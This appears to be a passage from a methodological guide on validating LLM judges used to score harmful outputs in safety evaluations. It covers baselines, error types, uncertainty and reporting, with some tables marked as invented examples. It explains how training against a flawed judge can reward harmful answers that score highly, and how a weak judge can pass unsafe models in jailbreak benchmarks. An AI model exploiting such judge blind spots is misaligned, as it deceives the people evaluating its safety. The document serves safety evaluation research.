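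Dedicated classifiers make better baselines, but researchers have to check them too. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of 85.07 on HarmBench but 44.36 on SafeRLHF. Llama Guard 2 scored 77.80 on HarmBench and 51.60 on SafeRLHF, so the newer version is not always the stronger baseline. A team could make its own judge look good by choosing SafeRLHF for the comparison.

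A fair comparison also includes each judge's speed and how much text it uses. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, found that a judge built from several cooperating models matched human labels best, with an F1 of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama Guard reached 0.90 while running 47 times faster and using about an eighteenth of the text. A laboratory that grades millions of answers might well do better with Llama Guard plus some human review.

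*SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark covering six scientific fields, compares candidate judges fairly. Because its material differed from that of earlier benchmarks, the team tested existing judges on it rather than assuming they would work. They hand-labelled 1,200 answers from six models. Llama Guard had classified half of these answers as safe and half as unsafe. The team then compared refusal-phrase matching, Llama Guard, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service and their own prompt against the human labels. Their prompt with GPT-5 agreed best.

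That is a good reason to use this judge on this benchmark. However, the team discarded the answers they were unsure about, which probably made the test easier for every candidate. To claim that the prompt caused the result, they would also need to show how GPT-5 performs with a plainer prompt.

### Refusal phrases, length and word overlap

Some baselines can be applied without understanding the answer. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes a common one that looks for 47 phrases such as "I'm sorry". It counts an answer containing any of them as a refusal and every other answer as harmful.

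*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares this kind of keyword judge with GPT-4 on 100 answers that three experts had labelled. The published percentages imply that 38 answers were harmful and 62 safe.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 5 of 38 | 3 of 62 |
| Keywords | 62% | 5 of 38 | 33 of 62 |

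GPT-4 did better than the keyword list only because it raised fewer false alarms. Both missed the same number of harmful answers, though not necessarily the same ones. The agreement figures don't show this, and a program that called every answer safe would match the keyword judge's 62%. There were so few harmful answers that the tie could be a coincidence, but someone worried mainly about missed harm couldn't use these results to justify paying for GPT-4.

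A length baseline classifies every answer above a certain number of words as harmful. It is a simpler form of the surface-feature predictors that Chen and colleagues used to check how easy the labels were to guess.

Older text metrics can also outperform LLM judges. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 ways of scoring harm. Each harmful request had four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which were safe, irrelevant or useless. A metric did well if it ranked the harmful answers above the harmless ones. The best existing metric scored 0.823 out of 1, and ROUGE and the similar metric METEOR did better than the LLM judges. The judges tended to overrate the harm in answers that agreed to help but supplied nothing useful, even when their prompts said to treat such answers as harmless.

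ROUGE and METEOR had an advantage because they compared each answer with a prepared harmful answer to the same request, and an irrelevant or empty reply shares few words with it. Researchers seldom have such a reference for new requests, and a dangerous answer that used a different method might score too low. The result therefore supports using word overlap as a baseline wherever references exist, but not using ROUGE as a general safety judge. Yang and colleagues also wrote a more detailed harm rubric that outperformed every earlier judge prompt they tested, which suggests that a better rubric alone can produce a publishable gain.

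### Finding out where a gain comes from

Suppose the team tests its new safety judge on 400 answers, half harmful and half safe. All figures in this example are invented.

| Judge | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | None | 50 |
| Length | None | 61 |
| Refusal phrases | None | 78 |
| G-Eval, coherence rubric | GPT-4 | 54 |
| G-Eval, safety rubric | GPT-4 | 75 |
| G-Eval, safety rubric | New model | 86 |
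| Plain safety prompt | New model | 87 |
| Dedicated classifier | Its own | 85 |
| The team's method | New model | 89 |

Of the 35 points between the first G-Eval row and the last row, changing the rubric accounts for 21, changing the model for 11, and the method for three. If the paper reports only those two rows, the method will appear to gain all 35. Compared with a plain prompt on the same model, the method gains two points, or eight answers. If one of these two judges is right and the other wrong on 40 of the 400 answers, the 95% interval for the gain is about −1 to +5 points, so the method may add nothing.

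How much of the improvement is credited to the rubric or the model depends on which is changed first. The new model might also score 54% with the coherence rubric, because it would still be judging coherence, even if it did so better. Changing the model first would then gain nothing, and changing the rubric afterwards would gain 32 points. Publishing the scores for every combination of rubric and model is safer than crediting a fixed share to each change.

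Tuning alone can produce a gain of this size. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, reports that choosing a separate cut-off for each benchmark raises the average F1 score by about three points. The classifier uses one rule throughout because, in real use, the kind of request isn't known in advance. In the invented comparison, a team that tuned its own cut-off and left the baselines at their defaults could produce the entire three-point gain. Every judge should get the same opportunity for tuning, on answers that don't appear in the final test.

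### When a quality metric is the right baseline

A quality metric can be useful in a safety comparison when a researcher wants to show that quality and safety scores diverge. For example, they might take 100 pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and find that G-Eval gives the harmful answer a higher relevance score in 80 pairs, while people consider the refusal safer in all of them. The researcher should use the published rubric for this test, since adding a safety criterion would change the question. If the claim is about how people use G-Eval now, the researcher also needs to test a current model alongside GPT-4.

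The same goes for a researcher re-examining a paper that used quality scores as evidence of alignment. They have to reproduce those scores before they can show that a proper safety measure leads to a different conclusion.

A quality metric is also useful for checking the side effects of safety training. G-Eval's original validation is relevant to testing whether a model writes worse news summaries after the training, because it covered a similar construct and similar material.

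*SHARD* (2026), a paper on making models both safe and helpful, has its judge, Gemma 4 31B, decide separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. On a sample of 50 comparisons, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters 75.5% of the time about helpfulness and 81.6% about harm. It did at least as well on harm as on helpfulness in this sample, although the 95% interval for harm runs from about 69% to 90%. Checking the two separately is the right approach even when the results are similar.

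### What each use requires

A judge may be good enough for one purpose but not another, so the table lists the minimum evidence that seems defensible for each of five common uses.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Error that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting outputs for human review | Human labels on a random sample of passed answers as well as flagged ones, repeated while the system is in use | False negatives, because nobody reads most of what the judge passes |
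| Ranking models | Human labels on answers from every model, and a gap that remains after allowing for the judge's errors on each | Errors that favour one model |
| Reporting an absolute rate | Sensitivity and specificity on outputs like those in the test, and a corrected rate with an interval | False positives when harm is rare, false negatives when it is common |
| Supporting a release decision | The evidence for an absolute rate, separately for each serious harm, with expert labels where the subject needs them and a limit set in advance | False negatives on severe harm |
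| Serving as a training signal | Tests with paired edits, human labels on answers from the trained model, and a different judge for the final evaluation | Harmful answers that the judge scores highly, because training will produce more of them |

Sorting is the least demanding use because people check the flagged answers, but it still matters whether the judge's errors are missed violations or false alarms. Dev and colleagues tested judges on 32 records of AI agents' actions, 16 edited to break the rubric and 16 edited to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 26 right, but Opus missed five of the violations and Gemini missed two. On those figures Gemini would be the better choice for sorting, despite raising more false alarms, but 16 violating records are too few to settle it.

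When a judge is used to rank models, its overall agreement with people can be badly misleading. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, checked GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on five models against human labels. Agreement ranged from 91% on one model to 13% on another. On the model with 13% agreement, all the disagreements, about 87% of the sample, were harmful answers that the judge had passed as safe. A ranking based on this judge could have placed a very unsafe model near the top.

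An absolute harm rate needs an interval that reflects its full uncertainty, and better statistical methods can provide only part of that. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a family of statistical models that can often describe the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. The report applies them to 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The same methods could show how much a harm rate might vary with the choice of requests, but they would not correct the error from a judge that consistently passes one kind of harmful answer. Correcting that error requires human labels.

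A weak judge can help to justify delaying a release, but only a more accurate one can help to justify going ahead. If a judge flags an answer and experts confirm that it contains working instructions for a serious crime, the company has a reason to delay the release whatever the judge's error rates. A clean result is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model is safe or that the judge missed the harm. An average over all requests is also the wrong summary for a release decision, since hundreds of harmless answers can hide a few disastrous ones.

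Training is the most demanding use of the judge because it searches for answers that score well. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each harmful request and training rewards the one with the highest score. If one answer in 100 is harmful but scores higher than any refusal, training will reward a harmful answer on about 15% of the requests (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The judge's mistake would be too rare to matter in an ordinary evaluation, but in training its share would grow as the model learned to produce such answers.

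The judge that guided the training can't be relied on to detect this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o mini cleaned the training data and also produced every reported rate of harm. The paper's human labels covered answers from before and after training, which is a partial safeguard. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which steers a model's answers while it writes them, reports safety results from each benchmark's official judge rather than its own internal judge. *SHARD* repeated its main comparison with two models that were not used for filtering or training, and both supported the original result. An independent judge is an improvement, but it may miss the same problems as the first, so people still need to read some of the trained model's answers.

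### What to report

The fullest guide to reporting is Chehbouni and colleagues' *LLJ Cards*, which has 45 questions on five cards: context, evaluation criteria, prototyping, pipeline and evaluation. The questions cover the validation of the criteria, the baselines, the prompts and models tried during development, and the harm wrong scores could cause. The team developed the cards around summarisation, safety alignment and data labelling, so they suit a judge moved from one of these tasks to another. *LLJ Cards* warns that researchers often assume earlier studies have validated a judge for every later task.

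The guide lets users decide what level of agreement is acceptable, and says moderate agreement may be enough if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. For safety, only suitability for the intended use is a persuasive reason. If every available judge misses a third of the dangerous answers, even the best one is unfit to clear a model for release.

Official guidance is newer and narrower. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that draft. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, tells evaluators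 to check an LLM judge against human judgments on a representative sample, apply the same rubric and grader to every model, report uncertainty, and keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's.

Most of this advice carries over to safety, but the document was written mainly for tests of capability. It excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A comparison can still be unfair when every model has the same grader, as GPT-4.1 mini's uneven performance on MultiBreak shows. NIST has since drafted a broader framework, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design evaluations around their own objectives. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the comment period ran until 6 October 2026.

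Researchers should report reliability separately from accuracy. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o mini judged the same answers six times, only four or five verdicts in 300 changed, and concludes that noise in the judge did not affect the findings. That conclusion is fair, but repeated runs do not rule out mistakes the judge makes consistently.

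For a comparison of two models, a short report might contain the following entries, again with invented details.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Model A gives usable instructions for fraud less often than model B on these 300 requests |
| The judge | Model and version, date of use, full prompt, settings and cut-off |
| The human labels | 150 answers from each model, chosen at random within the flagged and passed groups; three fraud investigators who did not know which model wrote each answer |
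| The judge's errors | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and the share of verdicts that changed on a rerun |
| The baselines | The same judge model with a plain prompt, a safety classifier and refusal phrases, all tuned on the same separate answers |
| Discarded versions | Four other prompts, with their results and the reason for stopping |
| The result | Raw and corrected rates for each model, and an interval for the difference |
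| What the labels did not cover | Languages other than English, and conversations longer than one message |
| The cost of a mistake | The company might release the model that gives more help to fraudsters |
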